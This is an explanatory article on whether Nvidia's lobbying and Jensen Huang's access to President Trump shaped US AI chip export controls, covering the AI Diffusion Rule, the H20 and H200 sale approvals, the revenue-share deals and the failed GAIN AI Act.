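# Has Nvidia's lobbying shaped or captured US AI chip export controls?

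## How the controls are made, how Nvidia lobbies, and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2022, US export controls have limited which of those chips it can sell to China. Successive administrations have tightened the limits, loosened them and tightened them again. Critics in both parties say Nvidia and its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, have shaped the rules to favor the company's profits. The White House denies this, and Huang says the policies he asks for would benefit the country. Huang testified about the dispute before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026.

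### How the controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power over exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. A company needs a government licence before it can ship a chip above the limits to a given country or customer. Commerce reviews applications together with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and a department that disagrees can escalate the dispute, ultimately to the president. The rules also set a starting point for reviewers, from a presumption of denial to an open case-by-case review, and changing that starting point can matter as much as changing the list of chips.

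BIS can move quickly because the statute exempts it from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and wait for comments, and because it can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. BIS sent Nvidia such a letter in August 2022, weeks before the general rules of October 2022, which Fortune (2023) reported disrupted the whole industry.

The 2022 limits applied to a chip only if it both computed and exchanged data with other chips very fast. Nvidia kept the computing speed, slowed the data link, and sold the resulting chips to China. In October 2023, BIS removed the data-link criterion and added a limit on computing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that met the new limits.

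BIS's main performance measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works on. Based on Nvidia's published specifications, the H20 scores about 2,400. The H200, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, scores about 15,800, more than six times as much, and the B200, from the later Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000. The measure slightly understates the H20's capability because running a finished AI model depends heavily on memory speed, and the H20's memory is nearly as fast as the H200's.

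The statute gives the authority to the president, so he can overrule everyone below him. He can tell Commerce to grant licences or rewrite a rule without a vote in Congress. Congress can constrain him only by passing a law, which takes his signature or two-thirds of both chambers. Sponsors of chip bills therefore try to attach them to the annual defence bill, which has to pass. One of these bills, the GAIN AI Act, failed in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) credited that outcome to the company. This arrangement makes access to a few people, above all the president, very valuable.

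### What would count as capture

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, especially to keep competitors out. Nvidia, by contrast, mostly wants fewer rules, a variant that the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture.

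Carpenter and the historian David Moss tightened the concept in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), partly because they thought scholars diagnosed it too freely. By their definition, capture occurs when an industry intentionally acts to turn regulation, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture must therefore define the public interest specifically enough for an opponent to dispute, then show that policy moved away from it and that the industry worked to move it. Ordinary influence, such as hiring lobbyists, arguing a case and sometimes winning, falls well short of capture. It is legal, and a company's opponents do it too.

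Export controls fit the definition awkwardly, since the two sides disagree about what the public interest is. Four questions make the problem more manageable, and each decision on chips can be put to them:

1. Did policy move after Nvidia acted, and in the direction that Nvidia wanted?
2. Would it have moved anyway, because of other companies, foreign governments or the president's own aims?
3. Did Nvidia also lose around the same time? A captured regulator should not keep hurting the firm that captured it.
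4. Did officials set aside the advice of their own experts?

A yes to the last question does not by itself prove capture, because elected leaders may overrule specialists for good reasons. The case for capture is stronger if the specialists had warned of a danger and Nvidia gained from the decision, particularly if nobody gave a reason for overruling them.

### Huang's case

Huang disputes what the controls should cover but does not ask for an end to them. He told reporters in December 2025, "I've said repeatedly that we support export control" (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*).

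Huang argues that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. The strongest form of this argument is that a ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei and other Chinese designers a protected home market. Buyers who would have chosen Nvidia instead fund the next generation of Chinese chips, and their engineers find the faults in the current one. Huang also says the restrictions have not slowed China's progress in AI, so they hurt the United States without benefiting it. He adds that China will no longer accept degraded chips and that American firms should offer it the most competitive ones they can.

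The main reply is that Beijing set out to replace foreign chips long before 2022 (its national chip fund dates from 2014) and will continue whatever Washington allows. If that is right, American sales supply China until its own chips are ready, without weakening its effort to make them. Chinese chipmakers are also held back more by a lack of advanced manufacturing machinery, which separate controls restrict, than by a lack of customers. The dispute remains unresolved partly because neither side can observe what China would have done if it had kept free access to Nvidia's best chips after 2022.

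Huang also wants the world to build on American technology. Programmers write AI software for Nvidia's chips through CUDA, its programming platform. Moving that software elsewhere is slow and expensive, so developers who start on CUDA tend to stay, which brings the United States revenue, standards and some leverage. According to Transformer's *Not everyone’s happy about Jensen Huang’s direct line to Trump*, published in March 2026, Huang and David Sacks, the technology investor who advised Trump on AI, share the view that America can win only if its companies dominate the market.

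Opponents answer that computing power is the scarce input, whichever platform it runs on, so a Chinese laboratory with more Nvidia chips trains a better model and competes harder with American laboratories. According to Brown, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, also told reporters that American companies need those chips themselves. The platform argument seems much stronger for Poland or the United Arab Emirates than for China, because customers in those two countries are not military rivals and really might turn to Huawei if Washington refused them chips.

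A final argument against the controls is that losing sales to China leaves Nvidia less money to design new chips. China supplied about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in 2023, according to Fortune. But between Nvidia's fiscal years 2023 and 2025, its revenue rose from about $27 billion to about $130 billion, and its research budget rose from about $7 billion to about $13 billion. Sales to China might have pushed both higher, but for most of that time demand for Nvidia's chips exceeded supply, so chips that could not go to China usually went to other buyers.

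Huang stands to profit, which affects how much to take on his word but doesn't refute any of this. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, skipped a meeting with Huang in December 2025 because he did not consider him "an objective, credible source" on chip sales to China.

### The lobbying

Nvidia began lobbying heavily only recently. *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025) cites data from OpenSecrets, which tracks corporate lobbying, showing that the company spent $90,000 in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023. Nvidia reported spending $4.97 million in 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of the industry. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) says this was seven times the 2024 level, which implies about $700,000 in 2024.

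Nvidia's lobbying spending began to rise as soon as Trump took office. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* (2025) reports close to $1 million for the first quarter of 2025, and Legis1, which tracks lobbying disclosures, reports $1.9 million for the third. Spending levelled off in 2026. Nvidia (2026) disclosed $1.29 million for the first quarter, and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports $1.25 million for the second. For the third quarter, POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia combined.

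These sums are modest for a company of Nvidia's size, and if lobbying budgets decided policy, Nvidia would have only middling influence in Washington. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, Amazon $17.89 million and Microsoft $9.36 million. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic, a much smaller AI company, spent $1.97 million, more than Nvidia.

In its filing for early 2026, Nvidia listed five in-house lobbyists, four of whom had held government posts. Stewart Barber had worked in the first Trump White House and for the US Trade Representative. Zachary Isakowitz had worked at the Treasury and then as legislative director for Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls. David Shahoulian had been an assistant secretary of homeland security under Biden. The five lobbied Commerce, the Treasury, the National Security Council and both chambers of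 Congress on the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act and amendments to the export regulations.

More former insiders lobbied for Nvidia through outside firms. Legis1 lists a team at Brownstein Hyatt that included Nadeam Elshami, former chief of staff to the Democratic leader in the House, and Ed Royce, a former chairman of the same Foreign Affairs Committee. BGR Government Affairs reported $120,000 from Nvidia for the last quarter of 2025 in filings with the U.S. Senate. Adding such fees to Nvidia's own total would count them twice, because a company's report is supposed to include what it pays outside firms.

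A larger figure has circulated since December 2026. According to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run an effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. CBS News ties the effort to both Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, where Teter has long been a board member, so the figure covers more than Nvidia's own lobbying. The association reported spending $1.82 million on lobbying in 2025, on many subjects besides China. Together with Nvidia's $4.97 million, that makes $6.8 million. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, found no source in the filings for the other $3.7 million. Part of the gap may be spending that doesn't legally have to be disclosed. ICCR,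 a coalition of activist shareholders, complains that Nvidia does not publish how much of its payments to trade associations goes to lobbying.

According to the summary in *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026), the same investigation found that Nvidia's lobbying staff grew from 4 in 2022 to 34. The 34 must include people at outside firms, because the 2026 filing lists only five in-house names. Unnamed former officials told CBS News that Teter "steamrolled" policymakers, and one who had worked at the association said that he had co-opted it against stricter controls. Three sources said that he spoke with senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. These are allegations, mostly from people who lost the argument. If the sources are right about the frequency of the calls, it is more telling than the other claims, because few companies can reach a cabinet secretary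 daily.

### The direct line

Huang's access to Trump probably matters more than any of this, and it is recent. Political Wire's *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting that Trump had not heard of Huang when his second term began. Lutnick helped to connect them, promising Huang "really easy access to the president", according to Moore's *How Lutnick Gave Nvidia’s CEO a Direct Line to Trump* (2026). Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, in April 2025. According to the Revolving Door Project, he also travelled with the president to the Middle East and Britain, donated to the new White House ballroom and joined the president's council of science advisers.

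A White House official told Transformer that proposals normally pass through a series of departments before reaching the president, but Huang telephones Trump or sees him in person, and the departments fill in the details afterwards. A Republican operative said that Huang was "in the building constantly" and had handled Trump better than any other technology executive. An industry source said Huang has leverage because Nvidia supports so much of the stock market that no president wants to see it fail. Most of Transformer's sources were anonymous, and the magazine warns that some envy Huang or distrust the AI industry. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and one of the few who spoke openly, has called for Huang's arrest. Even so, Huang's friends and enemies agree that he can go over the heads of the officials who run the controls.

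Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, told Transformer that Trump keeps open lines to business leaders everywhere and that the only special interest that sways his decisions is "the best interest of the American people". A similar defence doesn't depend on trusting the White House. *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang* (Spiering, 2026) presents the two men's friendship as a growing part of the president's own economic vision. If Trump already wants factories, investment and a rising market, he may listen to Huang because they agree. Huang's access would then be as much a result of Trump's policy as a cause of it.

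Nvidia can also influence policy through the companies that need its chips. The Information's *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy* opens with an episode at OpenAI, whose stance on advanced chip sales to China had been shifting. Noam Brown, a senior research scientist there, posted a news story about the shift on an internal channel and asked what the company's policy on chip exports was. OpenAI buys enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia is one of its investors. A customer in that position has reason to stay quiet even if Nvidia never threatens it, and this kind of pressure doesn't appear in disclosure filings.

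### The AI Diffusion Rule

The first big decision of the Trump period was about the AI Diffusion Rule, which concerned the whole world more than China. The Biden administration issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. It sorted all countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips freely. Countries already under restriction, including China and Russia, remained shut out. Everyone else, including Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel, faced a cap on purchases.

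The White House put the basic cap at about 50,000 advanced chips per country, and a government could double it by signing a security agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward the cap. Large cloud companies could earn a trusted status that exempted them from the national caps, but an American company with that status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7 percent in any one capped country. The rules were meant to prevent diversion, in which a buyer passes a legally sold chip to someone who may not have it, and remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power on chips outside China.

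Nvidia attacked the rule the day it was published. Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, called it "misguided" and a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret", and said it would weaken American competitiveness while doing nothing for security. In the same post, he praised the first Trump administration for laying the foundation of American strength in AI. Goldman noted that this was a marked departure for Nvidia, which had usually left such fights to trade associations.

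Many others also opposed the rule. Ken Glueck of Oracle, which rents out computing power around the world, had denounced it more than a week earlier, before it was published. The Semiconductor Industry Association urged Biden not to rush it through during a change of presidents. In February Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, asked the new administration to drop the caps but keep the security conditions for data centres. The European Commission objected that the rule split the European Union into favoured and unfavoured members, and Poland protested loudly. In April seven Republican senators asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule.

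On 13 May 2025, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Biden's officials had issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, with 120 days for comments afterwards. Such a rule can be properly repealed only by a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but Commerce made its announcement in a press release. It promised to publish a notice of repeal and, at some later date, a replacement, and BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule in the meantime. In effect, the administration had decided not to enforce a regulation that was still on the books. Older licence requirements stayed in force, including those for the Gulf states, and that same week Trump announced chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

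The AI Diffusion Rule would very probably have fallen without Nvidia, although the timing supports the case for the company's influence. Nvidia denounced the rule in January and multiplied its lobbying in the first quarter. Huang was at the White House with Lutnick on 30 April, and the administration dropped the rule two weeks later. But Biden had issued the rule late in his term, and Trump was undoing Biden's work across the government. The rule had also offended allies, and two of the largest cloud companies wanted its caps removed. The trade association's opposition was less independent of Nvidia, because Teter is on its board, but Oracle, Microsoft and the European Commission had their own reasons to object.

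Nvidia also failed to stop curbs on its H20 chip. The administration imposed them in April 2025, days after Feng and Allyn (2025) reported in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* that officials had shelved them. The end of the AI Diffusion Rule was a new administration dropping its predecessor's policy. The experts who led the rule's design had left office with Biden, and no career official at BIS is on record as having fought to save it.

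Nvidia's own contribution is easier to see in what replaced the rule. Microsoft had proposed removing the caps but applying firm security conditions to everyone. Nvidia had attacked the entire rule, and the administration replaced it with deals negotiated country by country. But Trump's interest in using chip licences as leverage may explain that choice at least as well. In January, before he took office, Goldman had suggested that Trump might want to use the licences as bargaining points in trade talks with the second-tier countries. A general rule, even a lenient one, would have given him less to bargain with.

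## The president's decisions to allow H20 and H200 sales to China

In July 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia resume selling the H20 to China, and in December he approved the much more powerful H200. He met Huang shortly before each decision. The approvals are the best evidence that Huang can influence policy, though each also followed a defeat for Nvidia.

### The H20

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory that used Nvidia's H20 chip, released a chatbot that rivalled American ones. Nvidia's critics in both parties wanted controls on the chip, and in February Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, jointly called for them. According to Feng and Allyn, officials had worked on the controls for months and were ready to impose them in the week after the Mar-a-Lago dinner of 4 April. Two sources said the White House then put the plan on hold, and one added that Nvidia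 had promised to invest in American data centres. It is unclear whether Huang spoke to Trump at the dinner.

The reprieve was very short, if it happened at all. Nvidia later told investors that on 9 April, the day the story of the reprieve appeared, the government had informed it that it would need a licence to ship H20s to China. On 14 April officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely, citing a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. That same day Nvidia announced plans to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years, but this did not win it an exemption.

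Chinese companies had expected the curbs and, according to The Information, bought $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and materials it could no longer use. It also failed to ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next. An account that goes straight from the dinner to the July reversal leaves out three months in which the curbs cost Nvidia about $10 billion in revenue.

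Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences. The Financial Times reported that BIS began issuing them only after Huang met Trump again on 6 August. On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. He said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had negotiated him down. Trump's account is unusually direct evidence that Huang influenced the terms of the licences.

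Trade bargaining could still explain the reversal itself. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the H20 controls "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", where American and Chinese officials had held trade talks. Lutnick tied the reversal to China's exports of rare-earth magnets. Washington also reversed a control on a product Nvidia does not sell. It restricted exports of chip-design software in May and lifted the restriction in July after Beijing agreed to resume some rare-earth sales, according to The Wire China, a business magazine. Bessent's account probably overstates how calculated the April decision was, since officials had been preparing the H20 curbs for months before China restricted rare earths that April.

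After the reversal, Nvidia still needed a licence to sell H20s to China, which it had not needed before April. An administration official told The Wire China that Trump had therefore controlled a chip that Biden had left uncontrolled. Former Biden officials reply that they would eventually have banned it.

The government was meanwhile losing expertise. The Wire China reports that BIS lost at least 30 percent of the staff who worked on export policy and licences, and that its head, Jeffrey Kessler, had limited access to Lutnick. The White House also closed the National Security Council directorate that had helped design the Biden controls. With fewer specialists left to object, it is difficult to say whether Trump overruled them on the H20. No official publicly explained why a chip that posed a supercomputer risk in April was, in Trump's word, "obsolete" by August. Two analysts told The Wire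 China that Trump's description closely resembled Nvidia's private talking points.

### The H200

Huang next wanted to sell China a Blackwell chip. Trump said in August that he might accept one with its performance cut by 30 to 50 percent. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, calculated that even at half performance, the top Blackwell chip, the B300, would outperform the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, and far exceed the 2023 limits. Saif Khan, who helped design the Biden controls, said unlimited sales of such a chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy", because buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

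Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October 2025. He said afterwards that they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that Huang had pressed for Blackwell sales and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick had talked Trump out of bringing up the subject with Xi. If so, senior officials could still prevail over Huang when they agreed with one another, despite his access to Trump.

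Huang had more success with the H200, an older chip. He met Trump again on 3 December, and on 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. Blackwell chips remained barred. Huang's efforts to persuade Trump on the H200 frustrated national security officials, according to a Financial Times report that Occhino (2026) cites in *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*.

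BIS turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 on the bureau's performance measure and stay under a limit on memory speed. The H200 qualifies and the B200 does not. An applicant has to meet several conditions:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity from them.
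- The computing power shipped to China in a given product cannot exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers in that product.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, keep the chips secure and stay clear of military uses.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.

A company writing its own rule would be very unlikely to include these limits. But the rule allowed sales to China of a far more powerful chip than the H20, nine months after the same administration had judged the H20 too risky to sell freely.

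### What each share is worth

A 15 percent share of $1 billion in H20 sales gives the government $150 million and leaves Nvidia $850 million before its costs. At 25 percent, the same amount of H200 sales gives the government about $250 million and leaves Nvidia about $750 million. The H200 figures are approximate because the government collects its share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States, and their declared value at the border may be lower than the final price. Nvidia could also pass some of the cost on to buyers.

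Either way, the company gains from a licensed sale if it would not have sold the chips elsewhere. The Treasury takes a share, which gives the government a financial reason to approve more licences. But the sums are tiny compared with federal revenue of about $5 trillion a year, so they are unlikely to have driven the policy.

### The government's reasons and the experts' objections

Officials defended the sales mainly as a way to keep China dependent on American technology. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack", while holding back Nvidia's best chips. David Sacks argued that if Nvidia stayed out, Huawei would dominate the Chinese market and use the profits to compete abroad. Both arguments closely follow Huang's. Trump added that the H200 sales would support American jobs. Bloomberg reported that he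 approved them after hearing that Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance, which would have made the sales less of a security risk.

The officials disagreed about how many chips China could make, and much of the case for allowing the sales depends on that number. According to The Wire China, Lutnick told lawmakers in June 2025 that China could produce only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. In August, Sacks attacked the Biden rules for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export. If Lutnick's figure was right, Huawei could not fill the gap Nvidia would leave, and American chips would relieve a shortage in China.

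Many security specialists criticized the decision to allow H20 sales. Liza Tobin, who directed China policy on the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden, said that the H20 deal gave China "a bridge" between its present shortage and its goal of self-reliance. In July 2025, Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and about 20 other specialists wrote to Lutnick to call the reversal a strategic misstep. They stressed that the H20 is very good at inference, the work of running a finished AI model, regardless of its score on the government's measure.

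The objections to the H200 were stronger because it outperforms any Chinese chip. Huawei's 910C, the leading Chinese chip when Trump decided, scores about 12,000 on the BIS measure. The H200 has roughly a third more computing power, and its memory is about 50 percent faster. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had also worked on the Biden controls, estimated that Huawei's 2025 output would provide about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, and that this proportion would fall over the next two years. Huawei can link hundreds of chips into one system that rivals Nvidia's, as the White House was apparently told, but doing so uses more of its limited chip supply.

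Washington cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each could buy up to 100,000 chips. That would allow up to a million chips in total, five times Lutnick's estimate of China's output for 2025.

Critics also argued that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American buyers. ABC News notes that manufacturing capacity, advanced packaging and high-speed memory were all in short supply in 2026. Nvidia said that H200 sales to China would not affect its American customers, and the January rule requires it to certify this. The H200 is an older design, so it does not compete directly for every part that Blackwell needs. But both use high-speed memory and similar manufacturing lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, and Nvidia's certification cannot show what those lines would have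 produced if they had not been making H200s for China.

The trade argument fits the H200 less well than the H20. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese negotiators wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-speed memory, which would have helped Chinese companies build their own chips. Trump instead offered finished Nvidia chips, most of which Beijing then blocked. Trump said that Xi had responded positively, and Chinese technology companies badly wanted the H200. Even so, the concession did more for Nvidia than for the Chinese government, which makes it easier to explain by Huang's persuasion, or by Trump's agreement with him, than by hard bargaining with China.

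### The legal objections

Lawyers objected to the 15 percent share on two grounds. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and the Supreme Court has enforced that ban strictly. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. Defenders answered that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay, which made the arrangement a contract rather than a tax. That argument is weak if the companies could not get a licence without agreeing to pay.

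The White House said in August 2025 that the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details of the deal. Weeks later, Commerce had not issued a rule to put it into law. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the company could ship some H20s under its new licences without paying.

The government's charge on H200 sales has a firmer legal basis. The chips must pass through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China, so the government could impose a 25 percent import tariff under a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. The Constitution bars taxes on exports but not on imports. Critics can still object that a tariff on chips that enter the country only to be re-exported is in substance an export tax. A court may never rule on the question, because Nvidia, which has the clearest right to sue, has little wish to endanger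 its export licences.

### Trump's shares and the ballroom gift

Trump owned at least $12 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025, according to his annual disclosure, and his accounts traded it more than three dozen times between January and September 2026, as ABC News' *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026) found. The White House says that outside institutions run the accounts with computer models that track stock indexes, and that neither Trump nor his family can influence the trades.

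Richard Painter, chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, warns that Trump or his appointees might favour policies that raise the value of Trump's shares, and that someone might trade on confidential government information. *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX* (Mollman, 2026), which quotes Painter, adds that the disclosures do not establish that Trump directed any trade or profited from a particular decision. The year-end figure does not show how much he held on 8 December, when he approved H200 sales to China.

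Nvidia gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, according to a Washington Post report cited by Occhino. The company asked to remain anonymous, but Huang publicly acknowledged the gift, without giving the amount, in October 2025, after the H20 reversal and before the H200 approval. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has linked the gift to Trump's later handling of intelligence allegations about Huang, a separate matter from chip licences. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other large companies also donated.

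No public evidence links the shares or the gift to either decision. They are still conflicts of interest, and when a president decides licences himself, no independent official is accountable for the decision.

### China's response

The Chinese government began to discourage purchases almost as soon as the US government allowed them. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including whether anyone could track the chips or switch them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such "back doors". Chinese officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, reportedly in part because Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended them. In the autumn, customs officers tightened checks on imports of Nvidia chips.

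As a result, the H20 reversal brought Nvidia very little revenue. The company reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, or about 4,000 chips at roughly $12,000 each. Earlier in 2025, in the quarter when it took the write-down, it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the licence requirement stopped shipments.

China also resisted the H200. In December 2025 Sacks conceded, "They're rejecting our chips", and said that China wanted to become independent in semiconductors. That was hard to reconcile with the argument that sales would keep China dependent on US chips. Chinese customs officials blocked the H200 in January 2026, and Beijing later let a few companies import it under conditions. The Information reported in July that China might approve fewer than 200,000 of the chips in total, for training AI models, and that officials wanted companies to use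 Chinese chips for inference where possible.

Deliveries were slow. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August the technology giants ByteDance (TikTok's owner) and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, but roughly 600,000 more were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes those figures to unnamed sources.

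Nvidia has not published a count of the H200s it has sold to China. It reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, which would be about 80,000 H200s at a rough price of $30,000 a chip. The stockpile in Hong Kong would be worth around $18 billion at the same price, so Nvidia cannot have booked most of it as sales to China that quarter. The $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion.

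On 17 November Kress, who was briefly interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Likely causes include Beijing's restrictions and caution on Nvidia's board. The new chair, Harvey Jones, acknowledged that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

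Chinese demand for Nvidia's products persisted. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export limits, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Those orders may shrink or face the same obstacles at Chinese customs. If a fifth of them go through at list price, they will bring Nvidia more revenue than licensed Hopper sales did in the quarter it reported them.

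## Congress, the GAIN AI Act and chip location checks

In September 2025, a few weeks after Trump confirmed the H20 deal, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren tried to limit his freedom to approve such sales. They proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the 2026 defence bill. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China.

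### How the GAIN AI Act would have worked

The bill's text, in the Congressional Record (2025), covered chips above set limits on computing power or on how fast they exchange data with memory and other chips. It would have covered the H20, whose memory moves about 4,000 gigabytes a second, nearly three times the bill's limit of 1,400. The limits on computing power alone would have just missed the H20, which scores 2,368 on the BIS measure against a threshold of 2,400.

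The main requirement applied to sales to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and to countries that host those countries' military or intelligence bases. An exporter applying for a licence would have had to certify that:

- it had announced the planned sale to American buyers, with the price and quantity, and given them at least 15 business days to ask for the chips on the same terms;
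- it had given preference to any American buyer who asked;
- it had no backlog of American orders for that chip or a comparable one;
- it could not foresee the sale causing a backlog or taking production capacity from American customers;
- it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms.

BIS would have had to refuse any application without this certification, and could still have refused one with it. A non-binding passage called for BIS to refuse licences for any chip scoring 4,800 or more, including the H200.

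During a shortage, the bill would have stopped most sales to China, although it was not formally an export ban. A company with a waiting list could not honestly have signed the certification, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked about a year ahead in late 2024, according to a letter to Senate leaders from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

In November, Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced a revised version as a separate bill. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, and no longer requires exporters to publish prices. It also applies to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operate. A new exemption would let a trusted American company ship chips to its own data centres in most countries without a licence, provided it kept most of its AI computing power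 in the United States and met security and ownership conditions. Cloud companies wanted that exemption, as investingLive (2025) noted, so supply was not their only reason for supporting the bill.

### How the bill failed

Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported the GAIN AI Act, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). Meta and Google took no position. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association lobbied against it. An Nvidia spokesperson said the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist" and would restrict competition in every industry that uses mainstream computing chips. The second complaint had some basis, since the September limits would have covered Nvidia's top gaming card. The November version largely addressed that concern.

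In September, David Sacks was already urging Senate Republicans to drop the measure, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). He failed at first, and on 9 October the Senate passed the defence bill with the GAIN AI Act in it by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Senators were voting on the whole bill, not on the amendment alone. The House had passed a defence bill without the measure, so it could survive only if negotiators from both chambers agreed to keep it.

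On 20 November, Bloomberg Law's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that White House officials were asking members of Congress to reject the GAIN AI Act. The White House's legislative affairs office reportedly joined the effort. On 3 December, Huang visited House Speaker Mike Johnson's office at the Capitol. Negotiators had already left the act out of the final text by then, or did so within hours. TTNews' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* describes the visit as the culmination of the lobbying.

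Huang's visit itself is very unlikely to have killed the bill. Sacks had been working against it for more than two months, and the wider White House campaign was public two weeks before Huang arrived. The White House also had its own reason to object, because the bill would have restricted Trump's power to license H200 sales, which he was considering and approved five days after the visit.

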